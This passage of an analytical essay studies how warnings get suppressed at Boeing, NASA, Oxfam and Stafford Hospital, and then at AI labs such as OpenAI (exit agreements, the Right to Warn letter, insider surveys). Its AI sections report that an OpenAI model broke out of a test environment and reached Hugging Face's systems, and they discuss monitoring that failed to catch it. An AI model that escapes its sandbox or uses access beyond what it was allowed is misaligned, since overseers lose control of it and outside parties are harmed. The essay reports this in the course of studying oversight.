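Congress ordered an outside review of this arrangement. The expert panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024, five years after the second crash. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting channels would protect them, and many did not know how the channels worked. Boeing had reorganized the unit that does the delegated work, which made interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

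### Whether suppression needs a mission

The 737 MAX and Challenger cases both show that an organization can discount its engineers' warnings without believing in a higher cause. In the Challenger case, the managers who reversed the engineers' advice worked for Thiokol, a NASA contractor. They gave in to pressure from NASA, for reasons the commission judged to be commercial.

A sense of mission may still contribute to warnings being overruled. The Rogers Commission described NASA's "legendary 'can-do' attitude", which had put people on the moon but also made it hard for officials to admit that they lacked the resources for another task. The managers trusted a machine and a procedure that had worked before, and pride in past achievements made that trust easier. This differs from the halo effect that De Bruin Cardoso found in charities, because nobody at NASA was excusing misconduct by an admired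 colleague.

Three disasters cannot show how much such pride matters, because they drew attention by ending badly. The comparison leaves out every launch that an engineer's warning delayed and every company whose managers listened. The disasters do suggest that managers would still overrule warnings without a mission. At Boeing, schedules, customers and a run of good luck were enough for this to happen, and an organization with both a mission and investors has all of these too.

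## How complaints were contained at Oxfam and an English hospital trust

Charities and public hospitals depend on people who may withdraw money or approval after bad news. Oxfam needs donors, and in the 2000s an English hospital trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, needed the approval of regulators and the health ministry. Staff at both Oxfam and the Mid Staffordshire trust saw serious misconduct or neglect, and some reported it.

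### Oxfam in Haiti

The January 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed more than 220,000 people. By August, Oxfam GB, the British member of the Oxfam confederation, had a team of 550 there, according to its *Written Evidence to International Development Select Committee*.

The first warnings came that June. In *An alternative perspective to the regulator's inquiry report on Oxfam* (2019), Andrew Hind, a former chief executive of the Charity Commission for England and Wales, reviews the regulator's findings. The country director learned that a member of the international staff was sexually harassing female colleagues, gave the man a final written warning and told head office in Oxford. The director also knew of allegations that three international staff were paying for sex, but the managers in Haiti apparently did not pass these on. In November a team from Oxford recorded ten cases of sexual exploitation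 and abuse by local volunteers and none by international staff.

The Charity Commission later said that Oxfam had missed early warnings. Hind objects that leaders in Oxford could not have acted on allegations they never received. Both points are fair, because the failure came at the third of the five steps, passing the message up. Helen Evans, who became Oxfam's head of safeguarding (protecting people from abuse by the charity's workers) in 2012, told MPs that the older system relied on people at a local level and that reports came through human resources (International Development Committee, *Sexual exploitation and abuse in the aid sector*, 2018). In 2011 Oxfam dismissed its HR manager in Haiti for failing to protect staff, and the country director admitted to paying for sex. Anyone in Haiti who followed the normal route would have had to report to one of those two people.

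On July 12, 2011, a senior employee bypassed them and told Oxfam's loss prevention team in Britain. A second senior employee then accused the country director. Investigators reached Haiti within two weeks and interviewed 40 witnesses. By early September, Oxfam had dismissed four people, and three more, including the country director, had resigned. Hind doubts that any other leading charity would have moved faster.

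Oxfam's investigation was harder on the witnesses. Three of the staff who left had bullied a witness, behavior that Oxfam described in its own report as physically threatening, according to GBH's *Oxfam witness threatened in sexual exploitation inquiry* (2018). Another employee received a final written warning for leaking confidential material that could have identified a witness.

The most disputed decision was to let the country director resign. Oxfam allowed him "a phased and dignified exit" if he cooperated with the rest of the investigation. Its rules banned staff from paying for sex with beneficiaries, or with anyone where prostitution was illegal, and managers concluded that in Haiti selling sex was illegal but buying it was not. With HR advice, they decided that he had not broken the code of conduct and that accepting his resignation was the only sure way to remove him. The Charity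 Commission found this hard to accept and said that Oxfam appeared to treat senior staff more leniently. Hind replies that the other men also faced accusations such as bullying. That explains part of the difference, but the code also required staff to ensure that their sexual conduct did not bring Oxfam into disrepute, and Oxfam announced disrepute as one of the charges against the others.

Oxfam also received two emails, dated July 18 and August 20, purportedly from a 13-year-old girl. They alleged that Oxfam staff had beaten her and had sex with her and a 12-year-old friend (Bulman, 2019, *Oxfam failed to act on reports its workers were raping girls*). Oxfam suspected a hoax because the writer used English, an anonymous account and a little-known press office address. The chief executive replied asking for more information, but nobody told the police. Hind says the email later proved to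 be fake. The Charity Commission concluded that nobody could now establish whether minors had been involved, and that Oxfam should have reported the possibility at the time.

Hind argues that contacting the authorities might have endangered the girls, if they existed, because selling sex was illegal. That risk was real, but it was a reason to choose carefully whom to approach, perhaps a child protection agency. Doubts about the emails also did not settle whether any of the women were under age, and Oxfam's own investigators wrote that they could not rule it out. This failure lies between the fourth and fifth steps, because Oxfam believed enough of the allegations to remove the men but did not pursue the most serious one to a conclusion.

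### What Oxfam told donors and the regulator

Oxfam disclosed the investigation voluntarily and repeatedly. The table compares what it told each audience in 2011 with what it left out. DFID was the British government's aid department and one of Oxfam's donors.

| Date | Audience | What Oxfam disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 | DFID and the public | An investigation into alleged misconduct | That the allegations were sexual |
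| August 18 | DFID | The country director had resigned, and the misconduct was not fraud | Why he had resigned |
| August 25 | Charity Commission | Nine staff had faced disciplinary procedures, some over "inappropriate sexual behaviour" | Prostitution and the possible involvement of minors |
| September 5 | DFID and the public | Six staff had committed breaches including bullying and abuse of power | That any of the misconduct was sexual |
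| September | Haitian government | The same breaches, and the director's resignation as the manager responsible | The sexual misconduct, including the director's own |

Only the regulator learned that the misconduct was sexual. DFID later told the International Development Committee that Oxfam had not mentioned this in any of its three letters.

After receiving both emails, Oxfam told the Charity Commission that there had been "no allegations, or evidence, of any abuse of beneficiaries". This could be accurate only if Oxfam disregarded the emails or did not count the girls as beneficiaries. Oxfam used that word for people who directly received its help, while the Commission thought it should cover everyone the earthquake had affected. A donor who read the statement would probably not have guessed that the women might be earthquake survivors who had received nothing from Oxfam.

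The Commission concluded that Oxfam's desire to protect its reputation and its relationships with donors had at times influenced what it disclosed. Oxfam says lawyers had advised it not to publish details of the misconduct. Legal caution may well explain the vague press release, but it explains the letters to DFID less convincingly, because Oxfam was willing to tell the Commission that the misconduct was sexual.

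The regulator asked no questions, although it had enough information to do so. Four days after Oxfam's report, it replied that it had "no regulatory concerns". Andrew Purkis, a charity trustee who had reviewed Oxfam's governance as a consultant, notes in a speech that Oxfam had explicitly invited the regulator to ask for more detail. Purkis and Kennedy summarize the speech in *Rough Justice*.

### The safeguarding team's requests for staff

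After Haiti, Oxfam opened a confidential hotline and built up a safeguarding team under Evans. Reports rose from 12 to 19 and then 39 a year, but Evans did not think abuse was increasing. She also gave out confidential surveys at training sessions, and the answers suggested far more abuse than the formal reports did.

The team had the equivalent of 1.4 full-time staff for 39 reports, or about 28 reports per full-time post. Evans asked senior managers and trustees for more staff, and they cited budget constraints. She said in a television interview that Mark Goldring, then chief executive, had stopped her from presenting a report based on the surveys, according to Civil Society's *Whistleblower says Oxfam and the Charity Commission ignored concerns* (2018). Goldring told the International Development Committee that Evans had been very successful in getting people to report. He said she had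 felt overstretched and that Oxfam had responded "gradually rather than dramatically", adding resources during 2015.

Oxfam's own timeline shows that the team did grow "gradually". It reached 2.5 posts in December 2015, after Evans had left, and 3.5 the following month. Oxfam agreed to expand it to six people only in December 2017. By April 2018 Evans understood that there were more than 80 reports a year, which would still mean at least 20 for each post. The Charity Commission found that promises of more staff were still unfulfilled in 2017. By Goldring's account, the leaders believed Evans but acted too slowly, so the fifth step failed. If he did block the survey report, the third step failed as well.

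Oxfam did more to counter fraud than sexual abuse, and donors' priorities explain this better than the reason Evans offered. That reason was much like the NGO halo effect: people who join a charity to do good find it hard to accept that colleagues are abusing those they came to help. But such people should be as slow to suspect colleagues of stealing, and Oxfam had five full-time posts for countering fraud. When Evans asked donors in 2014 what they required on sexual exploitation, nearly all wanted only a written policy. DFID had staff working on fraud and nobody working on safeguarding. Oxfam's letter of August 18 had likewise assured DFID that the misconduct was not fraud.

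Evans also said that her counterparts at other agencies kept hearing a circular argument from their leaders, who asked why they should spend heavily on a problem that had produced only a couple of reports. An agency with nobody to receive reports will get few of them, and the low count then seems to justify having nobody. Oxfam broke this circle by hiring Evans, but the rising number of reports then made the problem look as if it was getting worse.

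Evans took her concerns to the Charity Commission in 2015. She told MPs that it did not interview her or ask her any questions. In December 2017 the commission's *Oxfam case report* credited Oxfam with a strong policy framework and several examples of best practice, although the commission had also given it a list of improvements to make. Eighteen months later the commission found a "culture of tolerating poor behaviour" at Oxfam.

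### Oxfam's response and reforms

In February 2018, The Times published a series of stories based on a leaked copy of Oxfam's internal report. The deputy chief executive resigned almost at once, and Goldring gave notice later that year. In June 2019, the Charity Commission reported that its inquiry had found mismanagement, and it issued Oxfam an official warning.

Oxfam accepted the findings. Caroline Thomson, who chaired the trustees, said the charity should have been "fuller and franker" in 2011 and should have acted more decisively when its safeguarding team asked for resources. She said current policies would not allow the country director to resign without a fuller investigation, according to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019). The former leaders said through a law firm that they had acted immediately and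 in earnest, but recognized their efforts had been insufficient.

Oxfam GB's *Charity Commission Report* lists the main reforms. Oxfam tripled its spending on safeguarding, appointed a director for it and introduced mandatory training for 10,000 employees. It now has safeguarding contacts in every country where it works. It also hired an outside company to run a reporting line. An employee in Haiti today would therefore not need to go through the country director or HR to make a complaint.

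A more recent dispute at Oxfam involved complaints about its chief executive, Halima Begum, who left in December 2025 after a review of her leadership. The Times reported that 70 employees had signed a letter asking for an investigation (Civil Society, *Oxfam boss leaves charity after ‘serious concerns’ investigated*, 2025). Begum calls the complaints "false, prejudiced and malicious" and has filed a tribunal claim for constructive dismissal and victimization (Devex, *Ousted Oxfam CEO lambastes charity for 'brutal' dismissal*). A review commissioned by Oxfam found that the trustees had acted in good faith over her departure, but Oxfam has declined to publish it in full (Civil Society, *Trustees acted ‘in good faith’ over CEO’s departure, Oxfam-commissioned review finds*, 2026).

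The trustees did not protect the organization's leader, which is some evidence of change, but nobody outside can judge whether the complaints were justified without the full review. The letter is also ambiguous, since seventy people may sign together because they feel safe or because they expect managers to ignore anyone who complained alone.

### What staff reported at Stafford Hospital

The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries into the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, which ran Stafford Hospital. His 2010 report covered care at the hospital between 2005 and early 2009, and his 2013 report covered why the many bodies that supervised the trust had not stepped in.

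More than 900 patients and relatives contacted the first inquiry. They described patients who lay in soiled sheets for long periods, could not reach their water or got no help with eating. In the emergency department, receptionists with no clinical training initially assessed new arrivals. The trust had set out to save £10 million in 2006–07, about 8% of its turnover, and had cut more than 150 posts, including nurses. It was also applying to become a foundation trust, which brought more independence and required sound finances.

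Nurses filled in incident forms about short staffing but often heard nothing back. In October 2007 Helene Donnelly, an emergency nurse, said in a formal statement that two senior nurses who ran shifts in the department were telling staff to falsify waiting times. The government required hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge almost all emergency patients within four hours, and managers watched the figure closely. Donnelly told the second inquiry that colleagues threatened her and that she became afraid to walk to her car alone after a late shift. In 2013 the nursing regulator struck both senior nurses off its register.

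A junior doctor, Chris Turner, told the same inquiry that managers threatened nurses with losing their jobs if patients stayed beyond four hours. Francis found that many senior doctors had not pressed their concerns forcefully with managers and had "kept their heads down". These doctors had more security and standing than the nurses, so fear of dismissal was probably not the only reason. Some had apparently given up on management and withdrawn into their own departments.

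The pressure that caused the poor care also corrupted the evidence of it, because staff falsified waiting times. If a nurse writes that a patient left after three hours and 55 minutes when the patient waited for six, the board sees a department that meets its target. A sceptical director who checks Donnelly's complaint against the official figures will then find that they contradict her.

People at Stafford noticed poor care, and some spoke up. But the board saw their complaints mostly as totals and categories, which left out most of what had happened to each patient. The trust also discounted warnings because it put more faith in its targets and outside ratings than in reports from its wards. Francis wrote that its culture "ascribed more weight to positive information about the service" than to signs of trouble. Even managers who accepted that the wards were short of nurses were slow to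 replace the missing staff.

### Why outside bodies missed it

At least half a dozen organizations had some responsibility for the trust. The Healthcare Commission, which regulated quality, relied largely on hospitals' own declarations that they met its standards, and it inspected only a sample. Monitor, which approved foundation trusts, concentrated on finance and governance. It approved Mid Staffordshire in February 2008 without knowing that the Healthcare Commission was likely to investigate the trust. The Commission announced an investigation the following month.

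The regional health authority trusted the hospital's explanations. Local family doctors raised few concerns until the investigation began, and Francis judged the nurses' main professional body ineffective at Stafford. In 2007 a Royal College of Surgeons review called the surgical department dysfunctional, but the trust did not share it with the regulators. Relatives did much to draw attention to the hospital. Julie Bailey, whose mother had died there, started a campaign group in late 2007.

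Francis found that each supervisory body tended to assume someone else was responsible for checking. Adding supervisors can make this worse, because each one gives the others a reason to check less carefully. If they all rely on what the hospital reports about itself, their agreement is only one piece of evidence.

### The disputed number of deaths

Newspapers often reported that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died needlessly at Stafford. The range came from a statistic called the hospital standardized mortality ratio:

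ratio = 100 × actual deaths ÷ expected deaths

The expected number is how many deaths there would be at the national average rate for patients of the same age, diagnosis and other characteristics. Stafford's ratio for 2005–06 was 127, or 27% more deaths than expected. The trust's managers suspected that its clerks had recorded diagnoses badly, which can distort the ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients die when 800 deaths were expected from their records. The ratio is 125, with 200 excess deaths. If the records were corrected to show that many of the patients had been sicker, the expected number might rise to 950. The same 1,000 deaths would then give a ratio of about 105, with 50 excess deaths.

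Francis therefore warned that it would be unsafe to infer a number of avoidable deaths from these figures. Bruce Keogh, then medical director of the English health service, called such calculations "clinically meaningless and academically reckless". In 2015, Helen Hogan and colleagues tested whether trusts with high mortality ratios had more avoidable deaths by having doctors review the records of 3,400 deaths at 34 English trusts. The doctors judged 3.6% of the deaths avoidable, and the proportion was not significantly higher at trusts with high mortality ratios.

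None of this excuses the trust. The ratio could not be used to count avoidable deaths, but it was reason enough to visit the wards, where the neglect was plain to see. The managers could have watched the wards while correcting the records, but they spent their effort checking whether errors in the records were an innocent explanation for the ratio.

### Concealment and sincere belief

Some people at Stafford did conceal things. Nurses knowingly falsified waiting times. In 2006, a young man died after emergency staff sent him home with a ruptured spleen, and a consultant wrote in a report that his care had probably been negligent. The trust's lawyer asked the consultant to leave out the criticism, to spare the family distress and avoid bad publicity, and the coroner did not receive the report. The wish to spare the family may have made it easier to protect the trust.

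The board's conduct looks more like misplaced confidence. Its members could point to official ratings, improving finances and a regulator's approval. Francis blamed the board above all, for failing to listen to patients and staff, but he did not describe a plot to hide what was happening on the wards.

The Charity Commission said it had found "no record of a 'cover up'" at Oxfam. Hind and Purkis think the Commission's leaders publicized a harsher verdict than its evidence supports. Purkis says the inquiry was more a prosecution than an attempt to establish the facts, and points out that the Commission was itself being criticized for having asked nothing in 2011. Purkis's consultancy for Oxfam is a reason for some caution, but the point about the regulator's own interest is a good one.

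Oxfam's leaders issued a press release and wrote to the regulator, which they would hardly have done if they were planning a cover-up. But they were not fully candid. The word "sexual" appeared in the letter to the regulator but not in the letter to the donor, and someone must have chosen the wording of both. The leaders probably believed sincerely that they had dealt with the problem, and so saw little harm in describing it in the way that would damage the charity least. A rule that donors must receive the same account as the regulator would have constrained them, while a rule against lying would have had little effect.

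### What inquiries leave out

Oxfam became notorious partly because it had investigated the allegations. The Times worked from Oxfam's own leaked report, which would not have existed if the charity had ignored them. Evans told MPs that Oxfam was "doing more than most" yet faced the fiercest criticism. Asmita Naik, a consultant who in 2002 had helped expose sexual exploitation by aid workers, told the same hearing that she was sure some agencies handled complaints well, but that the sector was too secretive for anyone to know which.

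This selection can make failure look more common than it is, even while most failures stay hidden. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 charities each receive a serious complaint, and that 60 handle it well and 40 badly. If one in ten of the badly handled cases becomes public, but only one in 100 of the others, the public will hear of about 4 bad cases and 0.6 good ones. About 87% of the known cases will be failures, compared with only 40% of all cases, and the other 36 failures will remain unknown.

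Like the shuttle and 737 MAX disasters, the Oxfam and hospital cases can't show which features of an organization cause suppression. Hindsight makes this harder, because investigators already know which of a thousand incident forms mattered. Case histories are better evidence of how a warning can get lost, and on that question these two are detailed and fairly convincing.

After the second Francis report, Keogh reviewed 14 other hospital trusts with high mortality figures, whether or not they had been in the news. Eleven went into special measures, a form of close supervision. This suggests that Stafford was not unique, but the review included no trusts with ordinary figures for comparison. A regulator could get better evidence by drawing closed complaint files at random from many charities or hospitals and checking what happened to the problem and to the person who reported it. It would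 also need confidential surveys like Evans's, since the files contain only the complaints somebody wrote down.

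## What discourages reports at AI labs

People who think their AI lab is about to release an unsafe model often have only a prediction to offer, whereas a nurse at Stafford Hospital could point to a patient who had waited six hours. Lab employees may also have signed contracts that limit what they can say, and may believe that a delay would help a more reckless competitor.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

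When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024, he held nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. To be sure of keeping it, he had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have forbidden him to criticize OpenAI. He refused, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts.

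Vox published the terms that May. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or later broke it could lose all their vested equity.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the provision embarrassing and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Within days, Gizmodo reported on leaked documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, that used equity as leverage over former employees. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

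OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it could still have deterred former employees from criticizing the company. A former employee who had $2 million at stake and thought there was a 5% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $100,000 for making a critical remark.

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company dropped the nondisparagement clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it unless it was mutual. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress. Outsiders still couldn't tell who was free to speak, because anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) therefore invited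 former employees to announce that they were free, so that readers could draw conclusions about the rest.

None of this stopped anyone from talking to a manager. The agreement was secret, so many current employees probably didn't know about it and can't have been frightened by it. Its effect on internal reports was less direct. Managers have more reason to act on a warning if the person who gave it could later repeat it in public, and the agreement weakened that incentive. It also meant that former employees could not frankly tell new ones what had happened to the warnings they gave before leaving.

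The contracts may have discouraged reports to the government too. On July 1, 2024, a lawyer for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers sent a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The letter followed a formal complaint, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The complaint said that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC (Whistleblower Network News). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the agreements also appeared to make staff ask permission before taking concerns to regulators, and that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

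Senator Chuck Grassley obtained the letter and wrote to Altman in August, asking how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). An answer of "none" would have been hard to interpret, since an employee who wants to report the company to a regulator is unlikely to ask the company first.

### The Right to Warn letter

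By then Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees had asked for much more than the removal of one clause. Their open letter of June 4, 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
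- Companies should support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth demand is the most contentious. The signatories limited it by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should try that process before going public.

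Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatures themselves are evidence about who felt able to speak:

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. This is a very small sample. They also signed less than two weeks after the company stopped threatening people's equity, so their caution may not have lasted.

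### Where trade secrets end

Dropping the non-disparagement clause left the ordinary duty of confidentiality in place. Labs have good reasons for it, since a leaked design helps competitors and details of a weakness may help attackers. Executives also fear that staff could give away trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing", as Transformer puts it.

Some safety information is easy to separate from trade secrets. If a lab cut a test from two weeks to three days, an employee could say so without telling a competitor anything about how the model works. Other cases are much harder. In 2026 the news site The Information reported on supposed new model designs at OpenAI that would make it harder for researchers to check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. This is a safety problem, but it is difficult to explain without giving away something about the design, which the company wants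 to keep secret.

Confidentiality makes it harder for an unsure employee to ask an outside expert whether a worry is sound, though it does not prevent a report to a manager or the board. Some labs encourage contact with outside experts, but the limits may be unclear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations, so that nobody has to guess. Employees who could lose their jobs by guessing wrong will probably ask fewer questions than the rules allow.

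Secrecy also makes true warnings sound vague. When the Right to Warn letter appeared, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. That may be right, but someone with no specific failure to report would also have given few details.

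### Dangers that break no law

The Right to Warn signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Sayidali and colleagues cite a later example from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether American law would have protected them.

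The lack of a rule also makes internal reports harder to support. An employee who reports a falsified record can name the rule it broke, and a manager can check. An engineer who warned that a model might escape its test environment would have had no violation to name, and a manager could have answered that this had never happened. Like Boisjoly at Thiokol, the engineer would then have been asked for proof that nobody could have supplied.

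Warning about rare dangers also makes careful people look like alarmists. Suppose staff raise 20 separate warnings, each about a 1% chance of a serious accident, and the lab ignores them all. There is about an 82% chance (0.99^20) that no accident follows. Managers would most likely remember 20 false alarms, although every warning was accurate. Each was also worth acting on if an accident would cost more than 100 times as much as a fix.

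Faults that already exist are easier to recognize. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews in which engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives and support to act on them. The interviews suggest that even a well-understood fault can go uncorrected, though the findings may not apply to the leading labs because the engineers worked in fields such as finance and chip manufacturing as well as technology.

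### The argument for staying ahead

Some people at AI labs argue that powerful AI will arrive no matter who builds it, so the most careful developers should stay in front. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about countries. Willison reports that Amodei has warned that authoritarian states could end up with stronger models than American companies have. On this view, a delay loses a careful lab money and may also let a less careful developer take the lead.

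Boeing's managers also feared a competitor, but they could hardly claim that overtaking Airbus would make flying safer. A manager at an AI lab can refuse to delay a launch and sincerely believe that staying ahead of competitors is the safe choice. The engineer who found the problem may reach the same conclusion and never report it. De Bruin Cardoso found this moral justification in charities, though at an AI lab the argument might be correct.

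Whether it is correct depends on the size of the delay. A delay reduces risk overall when:

risk removed by the fix > rise in the chance that a rival leads × extra risk if it does

Suppose two weeks' work on a flaw would remove 1 percentage point of risk, and a less careful rival taking the lead would add 10 points. If the delay makes the rival 2 points more likely to lead, it adds 0.2 points of risk, which is less than the work removes, so the lab should wait. If the delay makes the rival 20 points more likely to lead, it adds 2 points, and the lab should launch. The general argument is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to decide what to do about a particular report. Somebody has to estimate how much of its lead the lab would lose in two weeks.

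The people who make that estimate often own shares in the lab. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that it was unsurprising for companies to decide that winning the race would be good for humanity, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". This incentive is a reason to check the estimate, not proof that it's wrong.

There is little public evidence of managers using the argument to reject a specific report, and some evidence that labs will stop when something goes badly wrong. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports Altman saying that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But OpenAI paused after the breach had happened, and an internal report is useful mainly because it can come before an accident.

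The race can also make reporting seem futile. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. Labs may be in this position if all would prefer to slow down together but each would lose too much by slowing down first. An employee might then persuade a manager that development is too fast and still see nothing change.

### A small profession

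In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, AI podcast host Nathan Labenz estimates that only hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people worldwide are in a position to spot critical problems over the next few years. Many of them move between the same few organizations. Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang led a team at the British government's AI institute, and Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Funding can overlap too. Critics of the field told Goldman that much research on extreme AI risks depends on funders tied to the effective altruism movement.

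An engineer who gets a reputation as a troublemaker at one lab may find that it follows them to the next, or to an evaluator that works with both. Leaving a report unsigned also offers little protection if, for example, only four people saw the test result it describes.

A close-knit profession can also protect its critics, because competitors who share a critic's worries may be glad to hire that person. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he now works at Anthropic. Competitors may be less willing to hire someone who accused a well-liked colleague of hiding a bad result. In the experiments on loyalty, people were also less willing to report someone they felt close to. A small profession may therefore discourage complaints about individuals more than complaints about company policy.

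### What insiders told AIWI

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a Berlin nonprofit that supports AI company staff who want to raise concerns. Its campaign page *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know of, or did not understand, their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or was even a trap. One felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically heard about anyone who took the training on internal whistleblowing, so even learning how to report could attract attention.

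The page does not give the number of people interviewed. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast that AIWI's early research drew on 170 governance researchers and "some insiders". In a survey of lab employees that Labenz described on the same podcast, about half doubted their ability to judge whether a concern was serious. All respondents lacked confidence that regulators would understand a concern or act on it. Unanimity is weak evidence if the sample is very small. If only three-quarters of lab staff held that view, ten respondents would still all agree about 6% of the time (0.75^10).

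People who talk to a whistleblower charity may also be unusually worried about their employer. AIWI has an interest in the answer, because it campaigns for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, and Koch co-wrote the article on Kokotajlo's case with Sayidali and Ganz. Labenz donates to AIWI. One AI company, which Koch would not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer.

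The findings are still believable, because the expert panel on Boeing heard much the same from the company's employees in more than 250 interviews. Better figures for AI may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI has developed with Coventry University for staff at six labs. AIWI plans to publish the results.

### Open dissent and specific failures

Lab employees do raise concerns in public. In February 2026, staff at OpenAI and Google signed a petition against the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight (Lee, 2026). In July, employees of several leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if necessary. It had 1,324 signatures by August. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394 and wrote that until their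 dismissal they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" at the company. Their account is strong evidence of an open culture because recently dismissed employees have little reason to flatter their former employer, though they also had reason to contrast the old culture with the new.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, told Goldman in 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what staff could publish. In a chilling effect, people stay silent because they fear punishment, even though they haven't been punished themselves. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial.

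The two petitions are different kinds of evidence. Employees who signed the February petition opposed something that their employers might agree to do, so signing it took some independence. The July statement contained no request that the employers' leaders had not already accepted. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language (Axios), so OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their company's leaders.

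Someone who makes a general statement about AI risk, even a brave one, avoids most of the pressures that discourage specific reports. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, signed the July statement under his own name and warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI. He compared it to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The comparison revealed no trade secrets, accused no colleague and delayed no product. If he had written that a particular team had skipped a particular test, he might have done all three. A lab can therefore allow open debate about whether AI will end civilization and still make it hard to report an inadequate test.

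According to Grassley, The Washington Post quoted employees in July 2024 who said that OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety, and says that these outnumber all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. AIWI selected the cases, so they can't show how often insiders speak anonymously or how many had first gone to a manager.

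The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best evidence that a lab can be open about a specific failure. OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Korbak worked on the investigation with METR, an outside evaluator. He and his colleagues count that work among their proudest achievements. But by the time they investigated, the model had already broken into another company's systems and OpenAI had acknowledged the failure. An employee who reports a flaw that nobody else has noticed has to convince the lab that there is something to investigate.

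## What happened to AI lab staff who spoke up, 2024 to 2026

Two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes an October letter to OpenAI in which 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives gave this account, citing The New York Times.

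The warning was specific and reached people who could act on it. By this account the executives did not dispute it, so the failure probably came at the fifth step, as it did when Boeing kept its production line running. But the account gives their reply in one sentence, which may leave out a lot, and they may have thought the existing monitoring was enough for the time being. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the congressman who led the group. In late October OpenAI announced that its new monitors, run on a replay of the breach, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This partly supports the two employees, though engineers who build a monitor after an accident already know what it has to catch.

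Most of the other public cases concern people who resigned or lost their jobs, and the dispute is usually about why.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

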